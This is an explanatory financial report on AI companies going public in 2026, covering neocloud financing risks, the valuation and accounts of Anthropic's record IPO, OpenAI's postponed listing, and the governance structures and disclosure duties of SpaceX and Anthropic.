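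CoreWeave has since changed how it plans to pay for growth. Intrator told analysts in November that most of the money for 2027 would come from customers paying in advance and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. Any new debt would be tied to particular contracts, as Lambda's loan was. CoreWeave had to change course because, as the worked example shows, a neocloud paying 16% can lose money on a contract that would be profitable at 7%.

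Other companies were already struggling to list. Goswami (2026), in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*, reported in September that smaller AI deals were faltering while the leading AI shares held up. In early October the Australian data-centre company Firmus cancelled a $5 billion IPO in its home market, days after signalling strong demand. *Nvidia-backed AI startup Firmus abruptly cancels $5 billion IPO* (Levi, 2026) reported that investors had questioned its proposed valuation of $30.6 billion, nearly three times its previous one. CoreWeave's October slump came after these decisions, so it cannot have caused them. Rising interest rates are a more likely cause of both.

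Lambda expects to list in 2027. In August it was in talks to raise up to $3 billion privately at a valuation of $12 billion or more (Dina, 2026, *Lambda is raising up to $3bn before an IPO*). By October it was seeking up to $4 billion at a valuation of $14.5 billion (金融界, 2026, *出租算力的Lambda积压订单增至500亿美元，投前估值145亿美元*). Private investors were still willing to pay more for a neocloud while public-market investors were selling.

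### Dependence on a few customers

The main objection to these companies is that most of their future revenue will come from a handful of customers, some of whom can pay only as long as investors keep funding them. Lambda's backlog (signed business not yet billed) grew from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September, and one contract with Anthropic accounts for $35 billion of it. CoreWeave's backlog nearly doubled to $55.6 billion in late 2025 because of contracts with Meta, OpenAI and the AI start-up Poolside, according to Fortune (2025). Cerebras has a $10 billion agreement with OpenAI.

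Some of these customers are riskier than others. Meta can pay its bills from advertising profits, but OpenAI and Poolside rely on outside money. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly worried in the spring that the company's revenue was growing too slowly to support $600 billion of spending over five years, according to See It Market.

Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, Lambda and Firmus, all of which use its chips, and it is now expected to help finance CoreWeave's growth. Part of the apparent demand for Nvidia's products therefore depends on its own money, which makes the underlying demand harder to judge.

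The companies' first answer is that customers have signed binding contracts. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave’s $132.5 Billion Backlog Comes With a Cost* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's backlog had reached $132.5 billion by the autumn. That is about ten times the company's expected revenue for 2026. Under take-or-pay terms, a customer cannot simply stop paying when it finds cheaper chips elsewhere. But backlog measures future revenue, and CoreWeave must still buy most of the equipment it needs to earn it. Some contracts are also easier to leave than others. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, for example, has a short notice period.

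They also point to unmet demand. Intrator said in August that CoreWeave's near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", according to Fortune (2026), and QumulusAI says a shortage of data-centre space is limiting its growth. If a customer failed while demand exceeded supply, a neocloud could rent the same chips to another, perhaps at a higher price.

Both replies are convincing if a single customer fails or rents fall gradually, but they are much weaker if investors turn against AI developers as a group. Several customers might then be unable to honour their contracts just as demand from potential replacements disappeared, and the neoclouds would still owe their lenders.

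CoreWeave's plan to collect payments in advance reduces this danger, because a customer that has already paid cannot default on that part of the contract. CoreWeave would also need less money from bond investors and more from its customers. If the customer is an AI developer that loses money, much of the advance payment will still come from the developer's own investors.

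## Anthropic lists and OpenAI waits

Anthropic and OpenAI account for much of the business that compute companies have signed, so how they raise money matters well beyond their shareholders. In April 2026, investors expected both to list late in the year. Anthropic listed on 19 November, in the largest IPO ever. OpenAI announced its confidential filing a week after Anthropic's but has postponed its listing and is seeking private money in the meantime.

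| | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | 1 April | Announced 1 June | Announced 8 June |
| Public registration statement | 20 May | 26 October | None yet |
| First trade | 12 June | 19 November | Reportedly in the first half of 2027 |
| Money raised, basic offering | $75 billion | $81.3 billion | – |
| Part of the company sold | 4.2% | About 7% | – |
| First-day gain | 19% | 17% | – |

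### Anthropic's route to the exchange

In late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion privately at a valuation of $965 billion. This put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft registration statement, which gave it "the option to go public" after the SEC's review.

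Investors were keen to see the accounts because no major AI developer had yet published a full set of its own. SpaceX's filing covered xAI, but only as one part of a rocket and satellite company. In *Anthropic*, published in June, the PitchBook analyst Rolfes (2026) described the coming document as the one "expected to price AI". He thought the quality of the business had been confirmed but its price was still open.

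The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on 26 October, 147 days after the confidential filing, compared with 49 days for SpaceX. Anthropic does not seem to have fallen behind schedule, since Bloomberg had reported in June that the debut could come in the autumn at the earliest.

The October accounts stopped at the end of June. Some observers suspected Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought 26 days was too short to prepare full statements to the required standard and expected the figures to follow. Anthropic added them on 2 November.

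Under the 15-day rule, the roadshow could begin on 10 November at the earliest. Anthropic published its price range that day, offering 825 million shares at $70–78 each. The day before, a representative had emailed banks different terms (about 866.7 million shares at $70–80) and then retracted them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), a blog post based on the filing and press reports, cites a report that Anthropic's outside lawyers had sent the wrong documents.

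### The offering

Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic used a conventional price range. In response to demand, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 on 18 November, $5 above the top of the range, and increased the offering to 980 million shares. The sale raised $81.3 billion, compared with the $64.4 billion it would have raised at the top of the original range.

Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of these shares, worth about $2 billion. Anthropic issued the rest, including all 155 million that it added at the last minute. It set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). That would be up to $16.3 billion, similar to the roughly $15 billion in shares that individuals received from SpaceX.

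The final total was even larger because the banks used their over-allotment option in full and seven companies bought new shares privately at the same price, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November.

| | Shares | Money raised, before fees |
|---|---|---|
| New shares in the basic offering | 956 million | $79.4 billion |
| Existing holders' shares | 24 million | $2.0 billion |
| Over-allotment option | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
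| Private sale to seven companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

The seven buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. All are chip or cloud companies, which stand to gain when an AI developer has more to spend. Their shares carry no votes, and Anthropic did not register them for public sale, so they add nothing to the float for now. More than a fifth of the money therefore came from a private funding round alongside the IPO. Because these buyers had reasons to invest besides the price, their purchase is weaker evidence that $83 was fair than a pension fund's order would be.

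### Trading up to early December

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and reached $114.99, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed at $97.17. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* that the shares fell 8.5% the next day, in a week when the Nasdaq lost 10%, its worst week since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. By 24 November they were below the $83 offer price, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026).

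The shares then recovered sharply. On 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That put the price at roughly $120 a share.

| Date | Price | Compared with the $83 offer price | Compared with the $111.50 opening price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | +34% | – |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | −13% |
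| 20 November, close | $88.91 | +7% | −20% |
| 24 November | Below $83 | Below 0% | Worse than −25% |
| 4 December | About $120 | +45% | About +8% |

Many of the buyers at the opening price were hedge funds that had missed the offering, according to Dina. Anyone who bought in the IPO did much better, although the first-day gain of 17% was well below Ritter's 50% average for offerings priced above their range. The sale was so big that this gain still gave buyers of the basic offering a paper profit of $13.9 billion.

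The first close and the December price suggest that Anthropic sold its shares too cheaply, while the price on 24 November suggests the opposite. An analyst quoted by Dina called the fall below $83 "the real price discovery", but the price had evidently not settled then either, since it rose by more than 45% over the next seven trading days. A single day's close is a poor test of an offer price when the market is this unsteady.

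Two features of the offering probably made the swings larger. Only about 8% of the company's shares could trade freely, a larger fraction than at SpaceX but still small. The banks had also covered their usual short position through the over-allotment option by 20 November, so they had less reason to buy shares on the exchange when the price fell below $83 a few days later.

Expected buying by index funds may explain a little of the recovery. Under Nasdaq's fast-entry rule, Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100 after its fifteenth trading day, 10 December, and traders can buy shares before the funds that track the index have to. But SpaceX's shares fell after it joined the index, and Anthropic's rise is too large for index buying to be the main cause.

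### Two values for the same day

Reports of Anthropic's value at its first close differed by almost half a trillion dollars because they counted different shares, though all used the same closing price of $97.17. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave $1.3 trillion, and *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gave a more exact $1.27 trillion. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026), published by ABC News, gave roughly $1.75 trillion.

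The lower figure counts the shares that exist. In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic expected to have 13.09 billion shares of all classes after the offering, worth $1.27 trillion at $97.17 each. *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, rounds the higher figure to $1.8 trillion and describes it as "fully diluted", meaning that it also counts shares that people, mainly employees, have a right to receive later.

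| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 | Value at $97.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the offering, as planned on 10 November | 13.09 billion | $1.09 trillion | $1.27 trillion |
| Plus employees' options and stock units | 15.93 billion | $1.32 trillion | $1.55 trillion |
| Plus the shares added on 18 November and the over-allotment | 16.24 billion | $1.35 trillion | $1.58 trillion |
| Plus the private sale, if the first row leaves it out | 16.55 billion | $1.37 trillion | $1.61 trillion |
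| Number implied by a value of $1.75 trillion | 18.0 billion | $1.49 trillion | $1.75 trillion |

The employees' awards consist of 1.77 billion options and 1.07 billion stock units, which turn into shares once they vest. These awards and the late additions to the offering account for most of the difference between the two figures. Another 1.5–1.8 billion shares remain unexplained, and the reports that use the higher figure do not break it down. Some of these shares might come from convertible notes that had not yet been converted.

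For most purposes the fully diluted figure better reflects what investors think the whole company is worth. It counts employees' options as shares, and nearly all of Anthropic's options are certain to become shares unless the price collapses. Employees can exercise them at an average of $2.91 a share, according to Cameron, so they would pay about $5 billion for shares worth $172 billion at the first close.

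The lower figure, $1.27 trillion, is better for comparisons because other companies' market values usually exclude options. The Associated Press compared Anthropic's $1.75 trillion, which includes options, with SpaceX's $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day, which counts only issued shares. By issued shares alone, SpaceX was worth about 65% more than Anthropic, not 20%. Cameron mixed the two methods in one sentence, saying that Anthropic's value fell from more than $2 trillion during the day to $1.27 trillion at the close. Readers could conclude that the company had lost over a third of its value in an afternoon, when the shares closed only 15% below their high.

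Valuations in private funding rounds normally include options, so May's $965 billion should be compared with Anthropic's fully diluted value, which was about $1.49 trillion at the offer price. Excluding the new money from the IPO and the private sale, that value was about $1.38 trillion, so investors valued the existing business roughly 40% more highly than they had less than six months earlier. At the early December price, the company was worth about $1.6 trillion on its issued shares, or $2.2 trillion fully diluted.

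### The accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the $1.38 billion of a year earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures from the amended filing. The first-quarter figures in the table are the first-half figures minus those for the second quarter.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
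|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | In first half |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | In first half |
| First half | $16.3 billion | −$0.7 billion | $80.7 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $23.3 billion |

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. That would still be extraordinary for almost any other company, but Anthropic's valuation assumes years of very fast growth. Mowshowitz blames a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters.

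Most customers are businesses that have rapidly increased their spending. About 250 of them had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year. Net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' current spending with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900%. This growth does not depend on constantly finding new customers, but existing customers could also cut back quickly, and they cannot multiply their spending by nine every year.

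Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It attributes the loss mainly to two items:

- **Short-term compute, $5.0 billion.** Anthropic needed more capacity than its long-term contracts provided and rented the rest at short notice, at much higher prices.
- **Donation matching, $2.0 billion.** Anthropic matches certain donations by its employees. This charge used no cash in the quarter.

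Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The $5.0 billion compute bill is harder to exclude because it covers the full cost of the capacity, not just the extra cost of renting late, and Anthropic would have had to pay for that capacity in any case. If long-term contracts had cost half as much, for example, it would have saved $2.5 billion.

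Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power in the quarter, up from 68 cents a year earlier, according to Dina. That implies a compute bill of nearly $10 billion, about half of it for short-term capacity. The rise in revenue per dollar of compute is the most encouraging figure in the accounts, since it shows revenue growing much faster than the cost of the chips. Long-term capacity should lower that cost further, but only if demand lasts, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on compute and infrastructure.

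Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating margin, which excludes donation charges and share-based pay. This margin fell from 19% to 15%, while adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. Share-based pay is a real cost to shareholders, so the true margin is lower than the adjusted one, but the donation charge makes the business look worse in the official margin than it was.

### Why the net loss was so large

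The net loss of $23.3 billion was about 40 times the operating loss. In the first half, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, put the net loss in the headline. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares, which added to the reported loss as Anthropic's shares became more valuable.

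Suppose a company borrows $100 million through notes that convert into 10 million shares, worth $10 each at the time. A year later the shares are worth $50. The notes are now worth at least $500 million, because their holders can swap them for shares worth that much. If the company records the notes at their current value, it must raise the debt on its books from $100 million to $500 million and report the $400 million difference as a loss, even though it hasn't paid that money to anyone. When the holders convert, the debt disappears and the company issues 10 million new shares.

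Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* states that "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge" and cites Amazon, which reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mostly from preferred stock in Anthropic. The principle holds for convertible notes, but Amazon is an imperfect example because a company generally books such a charge only on instruments it treats as debt, and most preferred stock does not count as debt.

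The charge has almost no bearing on whether Anthropic can pay its bills. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. Anthropic had an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026, so his conclusion that it is profitable goes a little too far, but it was clearly not burning through its investors' money.

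The loss still matters economically to the older shareholders. In the example, the company received $100 million for shares that it could now sell for $500 million, so its other owners hold a smaller part of a valuable business. IPO investors do not bear this cost again if the share count they relied on included the shares from the notes. The charges will stop once all the notes have turned into shares, which Mowshowitz says has in effect already happened.

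### What a listing gave Anthropic

Anthropic had enough money to stay in business without listing in November. Its reserves were more than 250 times its third-quarter operating loss, and it had raised $65 billion privately in May. But the reserves are much smaller relative to the spending it has promised, and listing then let it sell shares while it was still growing very fast.

Anthropic's shareholders also wanted a way to sell. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock at the offer price, and Bessemer Venture Partners held about $10 billion, according to Dina. Stakes this large are hard to sell privately because few buyers can afford them. Matt Murphy of Menlo said a venture fund's job is to get "dollars back into foundations and endowments", which are typical investors in such funds.

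At the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, its current and former employees held options and other awards worth over $270 billion. The company had around 5,300 employees at the time. Private share sales can turn some of those awards into cash, but even a record private round would cover less than half of that amount. The listing did not let everyone sell at once either, and existing holders sold only $2 billion of shares in the IPO itself.

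### OpenAI's change of plan

OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June, but before the end of the month the press reported a delay. By September it was looking for private money, and in December it was reportedly seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than it had sought in September. It now reportedly plans to list in the first half of 2027.

OpenAI's draft registration statement is still confidential, so outsiders know its reasons for waiting only from press reports and public statements by its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic helps test the several plausible explanations. Anything that affected both companies equally may have made OpenAI hesitate, but it cannot explain why only Anthropic went ahead.

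OpenAI was at least ready to start the process, since it had a draft for the SEC in June. The reported delay came within about three weeks, which is probably too soon for problems in the SEC's review to have caused it, because the staff would hardly have finished a first round of comments. OpenAI's accounts are complicated. By Cape Fear Advisors' reading, close to half of its roughly $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and also an investor, and it had about $40 billion of charges below the operating line. But Anthropic also had huge charges of this kind and explained them in its prospectus.

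OpenAI's business may have been less ready for a listing than its paperwork was. Its finance chief was reportedly already worried about slow revenue growth in the spring, and a private company can work on that problem without publishing quarterly figures. This explanation does distinguish OpenAI from Anthropic, whose revenue more than doubled in the second quarter.

If OpenAI had listed in the autumn, investors would have compared it in detail with Anthropic, which had just overtaken it in value. At the offer price, Anthropic's fully diluted value was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. At the same multiple, OpenAI would need annual revenue of about $57 billion to be worth $1.25 trillion, and more if investors expected it to grow more slowly than Anthropic. By waiting, OpenAI can see what investors will pay for Anthropic before setting its own price.

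The reduced terms in December suggest that private investors were also resisting OpenAI's price. But those terms came six months after the original decision in June, so they cannot explain it. Valuation better explains why OpenAI kept waiting than why it first delayed its offering.

SpaceX's volatility may have strengthened the case for caution inside OpenAI, but it is a weak explanation for why OpenAI waited and Anthropic listed. SpaceX began trading four days after OpenAI's announcement and first fell the following week, but its shares were still above their offer price at the end of June, and the worst losses came in July. Anthropic continued its preparations despite the same fall, then listed in a very bad week for the Nasdaq, when investors were already nervous about a possible AI bubble.

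A listed developer that halts a training run or holds back a model for safety reasons may have to explain the lost revenue to shareholders, and its share price may drop the same day. This is a reasonable concern about any AI company's IPO, but it did not stop Anthropic from pursuing one. Anthropic warned in its amended filing that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up research. Mowshowitz complains that it nonetheless played down the dangers in its prospectus to sound like a normal company. If he is right, going public does pressure developers to discuss risk less openly, and OpenAI could have wanted to avoid that. But safety is also a flattering reason for a delay, and a company with disappointing growth would have a strong incentive to mention it.

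**Freedom as a private company.** By waiting, OpenAI keeps its results from competitors for longer. Every company that stays private has this advantage, and OpenAI had it before it filed. It matters most when a company can raise enough money without going public, as OpenAI could. It raised $122 billion privately in early 2026, slightly more than Anthropic raised from its IPO and private sale combined.

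OpenAI most likely waited because it was growing more slowly than it needed to, did not want to test its valuation in the public market, and had enough private money to delay. SpaceX's falling shares and worries about safety may also have contributed. The evidence is indirect, and OpenAI's own documents could change this explanation. Once OpenAI publishes its registration statement and the earlier drafts, investors will be able to see how its description of the business changed while it waited.

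### Private money or public money

Anthropic and OpenAI both used private money for as long as it suited them, so their choices are more similar than they look. Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately on the day its IPO closed, and OpenAI still plans to go public.

Investors in a private round, though, often receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or fails. IPO buyers usually get ordinary shares without this protection. Private investors may accept a higher valuation in return for it, so a company valued at $1.25 trillion in a private round can be worth less than one valued at $1.25 trillion on an exchange.

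A private company's valuation also stays fixed until its next funding round. Between 24 November and 4 December, Anthropic's fully diluted value rose from less than $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion. OpenAI's prospects surely changed too, but it had no public share price to reflect that. The lack of a public price spares OpenAI some embarrassment and its employees some anxiety, but it also leaves them less certain of what their shares would sell for.

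OpenAI would give up little ownership to raise the $20 billion it is seeking. It would sell about 1.6% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 2% at $1 trillion. Anthropic, by contrast, issued about 1.4 billion new shares in November, roughly a tenth of those now outstanding. A company that expects a better price next year has good reason to sell as little as possible now, so a small round fits a plan to list in 2027. The round would be a poor substitute for the listing, because $20 billion is only a sixth of what OpenAI raised early in 2026.

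Waiting is also a gamble on the market. If Anthropic's shares hold their gains, OpenAI will have a helpful comparison and investors who are used to reading an AI developer's accounts. If the shares fall, investors will probably offer less for OpenAI too, whatever its own results. Somesh Dash of the venture firm IVP told CNBC that he hoped to see at least six AI companies list at more than $10 billion each in late 2027.

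OpenAI would also compete with sellers of its rivals' shares. SpaceX's later lock-ups expire in steps until 17 May 2027, and Elon Musk may sell from 12 June. If Anthropic's insiders agreed to the typical 180 days, they can also sell from about mid-May. A listing in the first quarter would avoid the heaviest selling but would leave OpenAI little time to finish its audited 2026 accounts, which investors will want to see first.

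## Who controls a listed AI company and what it must disclose

A company that lists its shares gains owners who can vote and sue, and it must disclose far more than it did as a private company. SpaceX and Anthropic both publish what the rules require, but each set up its shares so that public shareholders cannot outvote the founders.

### Ten votes per share at SpaceX

The public bought SpaceX's Class A shares, each of which has a tenth as many votes as a Class B share. A dual-class structure like this lets founders sell much of a company and keep most of the votes.

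Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founder owns 10 shares with ten votes each, and the other 90 shares have one vote each. The founder casts 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, while owning 10% of the equity. With ten votes per share, a founder needs just over 9% of the equity for a majority.

Elon Musk owns far more than that. The table uses the share counts in SpaceX's June filing, which here include the over-allotment shares but not Musk's unexercised options.

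| | Musk | Everyone else | Musk's portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 0.85 billion | 6.61 billion | 11% |
| Class B shares | 5.22 billion | 0.48 billion | 92% |
| All shares | 6.07 billion | 7.09 billion | 46% |
| Votes | 53.0 billion | 11.4 billion | 82.3% |

The cover of the filing lists Musk's share of the votes as 82.4%, assuming that the banks buy no extra shares. They bought all the extra shares available to them, so his share after the offering was 82.3%. About a fifth of all votes come from his 1.3 billion unearned Class B shares. Without those he would own about 40% of the company and still cast 78% of the votes.

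Musk has even more control over the board. Class B holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, and only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so Musk's voting power falls as he sells. But he can elect most of the board as long as he holds more than half of the remaining Class B shares. If the other Class B holders kept theirs, he could sell about 92% of his stake and keep that power while owning less than 4% of SpaceX.

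Under Nasdaq's rules, SpaceX is a "controlled company" because one person has more than half the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, and it can let insiders sit on the committees that nominate directors and set executives' pay. SpaceX said it would use some of these exemptions.

The usual checks on a chief executive's outside interests are weak too. SpaceX's charter lets Musk own competing businesses and take opportunities to them before SpaceX. He also runs Tesla, which is working with SpaceX on two joint projects. As of June, the companies had not settled the financial terms or who would own the intellectual property.

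### What SpaceX's other shareholders can do

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and it has adopted several limits on shareholders that Texas law permits.

| What a Class A shareholder may want to do | What SpaceX's rules require |
|---|---|
| Elect directors | One vote per share, but Musk's votes decide |
| Put a proposal to a shareholder vote | Hold 3% of the voting shares for six months, alone or in a group, and solicit holders of 67% of the votes |
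| Sue directors on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) | Hold 3% of the shares, alone or in a group |
| Sue over their own losses | Sue individually, without a jury, in the Texas Business Court, or in arbitration if a court refuses to send the case there |

SpaceX put the value of a 3% holding at about $53 billion at the offer price. That is about 395 million shares, more than 60% of the number it sold in the IPO. Nobody can meet the solicitation rule's 67% threshold without soliciting Musk, because all other shareholders together have less than 18% of the votes. Director nominations are exempt from these proposal rules, but an outside nominee would still need Musk's votes.

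A group that does reach 3% has a hard case to prove. Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. The group must show a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

The ban on class actions probably matters most for small investors. Someone who received 20 shares in the IPO and sold them at the close on 31 July lost about $530. Hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to recover that sum on their own, even if SpaceX had misled them, but thousands of such claims together could support a serious case.

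Courts may not enforce some of these rules. SpaceX concedes that its attempt to move claims under federal securities law into a Texas state court is untested, but a federal district court upheld a similar 3% threshold at another Texas company. The rules bind only shareholders, so the SEC can still sue SpaceX for misleading them.

### Anthropic's legal form and its trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is a type of for-profit company. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

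The law does not specify how much weight each interest gets. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this corporate form as allowing a board to pursue its mission alongside profit. In practice, the form helps directors defend a costly safety decision against angry investors but seldom forces them to make one. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of a listed company's shares sue to enforce the balancing duty, far less than the $53 billion required at SpaceX. The wider public, whom the mission is supposed to benefit, cannot sue.

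Anthropic therefore added a body to choose directors who would take the mission seriously. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

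The trust formally kept its power after the listing, and its share has no expiry date. The listing also gave the founders' company, Founder LLC, one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven founders can decide how the share is voted. If they cannot form a majority, the share follows the Class A vote.

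Anthropic's seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together they hold roughly 10% of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Unlike Musk, they lose no control by giving shares away, because their votes depend on membership of Founder LLC, not on how many shares they own. A founder could give away 98% and keep the same say. This makes it easier for founders to give shares away, but it also means that people with almost no money at stake could one day outvote all the investors who do have money at stake.

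| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects most of the board | Musk, through Class B | The trust, through Class T |
| Who decides other shareholder votes | Musk, with 82.3% | The founders, with 50.1% |
| What would end the founders' control | Musk selling most of his Class B shares | Fewer than three founders left in Founder LLC for 90 days |
| What directors must serve | The interests of the corporation | A balance of shareholders, affected people and the mission |

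### How firm the trust's majority is

The trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, but in October one of those four seats was empty. That left three trust appointees and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the venture investor Yasmin Razavi. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), the charter then in force let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie.

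Even if the trust fills the seat, it may not control a majority of the board. The Chinese news site ifeng, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a limit on the trust's power over one of its four directors, the "designated" one. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its decision to remove that director without cause, and put the question to an employee vote. If that is right, the trust can count on only three of the seven seats by itself, and employees may decide the fourth, which would give it a majority. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

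What could end the trust altogether is less clear. Before the listing, converting its share into an ordinary one required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But the trust is also governed by a separate agreement, which was not public in early October. loops presumes that this agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Such a clause would matter more than anything in the charter.

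The choice of trustees is another weak point. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. The four in office in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. They look well qualified to oversee a large institution, but none is best known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint, calling the trust a good governance body and "not an AI safety body". He also expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

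### What the companies have to publish

An outside auditor checks a listed company's annual accounts, but investors wait longer for assurance about the systems that produce the figures. SpaceX warned in June that it had found deficiencies in its financial controls and had not yet tested them to the standard for public companies. Its management and auditor do not have to report on those controls until its second annual report, probably in early 2028. Rules the SEC proposed in May could delay the auditor's report by several more years.

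Companies must also file their most important contracts, although they can black out some sensitive terms. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, went through the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's filing and found several terms that bear on who has influence over the company:

- Broadcom can finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent at 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the whole amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe almost $65 billion.
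- Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets.
- Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%.
- Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

Related-party rules cover transactions in which a director, an executive or a large shareholder has a personal interest. They matter a great deal at SpaceX because of Musk's other companies. At Anthropic, the more important overlaps are with suppliers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom rents equipment to Anthropic, offers to lend it the rent and has owned about $1 billion of its shares since 20 November. Google paid Anthropic about $10 billion for shares, but the purchase reduced the funding Anthropic could still request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. Counting both the purchase and the original promise would therefore overstate Anthropic's resources.

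A filing can also reveal information about companies that have not listed. SpaceX's registration statement, published almost five months before Anthropic's, discussed the compute agreements between the two companies. In it, SpaceX also warned that some compute customers might depend on outside capital to pay their bills.

Between quarterly reports, a company must announce certain major events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. These include a major new contract, a chief executive's departure and a cyberattack that the company judges important to investors. Because the list consists of business events, a dangerous incident in an AI laboratory would not necessarily qualify, even if it mattered greatly to the public.

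Anthropic also plans to report on its mission every year. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses its progress towards five goals, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take that progress "on faith". The trust adds a useful closing commentary, but the report is weaker evidence than the company's audited accounts because Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment itself.

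### AI safety as a risk to investors

The risk factors in a prospectus warn buyers how they might lose money. They also protect the company, because an investor who was warned of a danger will struggle to claim that the company hid it. Lawyers therefore include almost every danger they can think of, so a general warning is little evidence of how seriously the company takes that danger.

Anthropic's filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that it contains little about risks to anyone other than investors, and calls for a second prospectus. Mowshowitz finds that the filing raises existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of alignment (getting AI to act as intended) as ordinary engineering. These criticisms are fair if the filing is judged by what the public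 needs, but a document written to sell shares was always likely to fall short of that standard.

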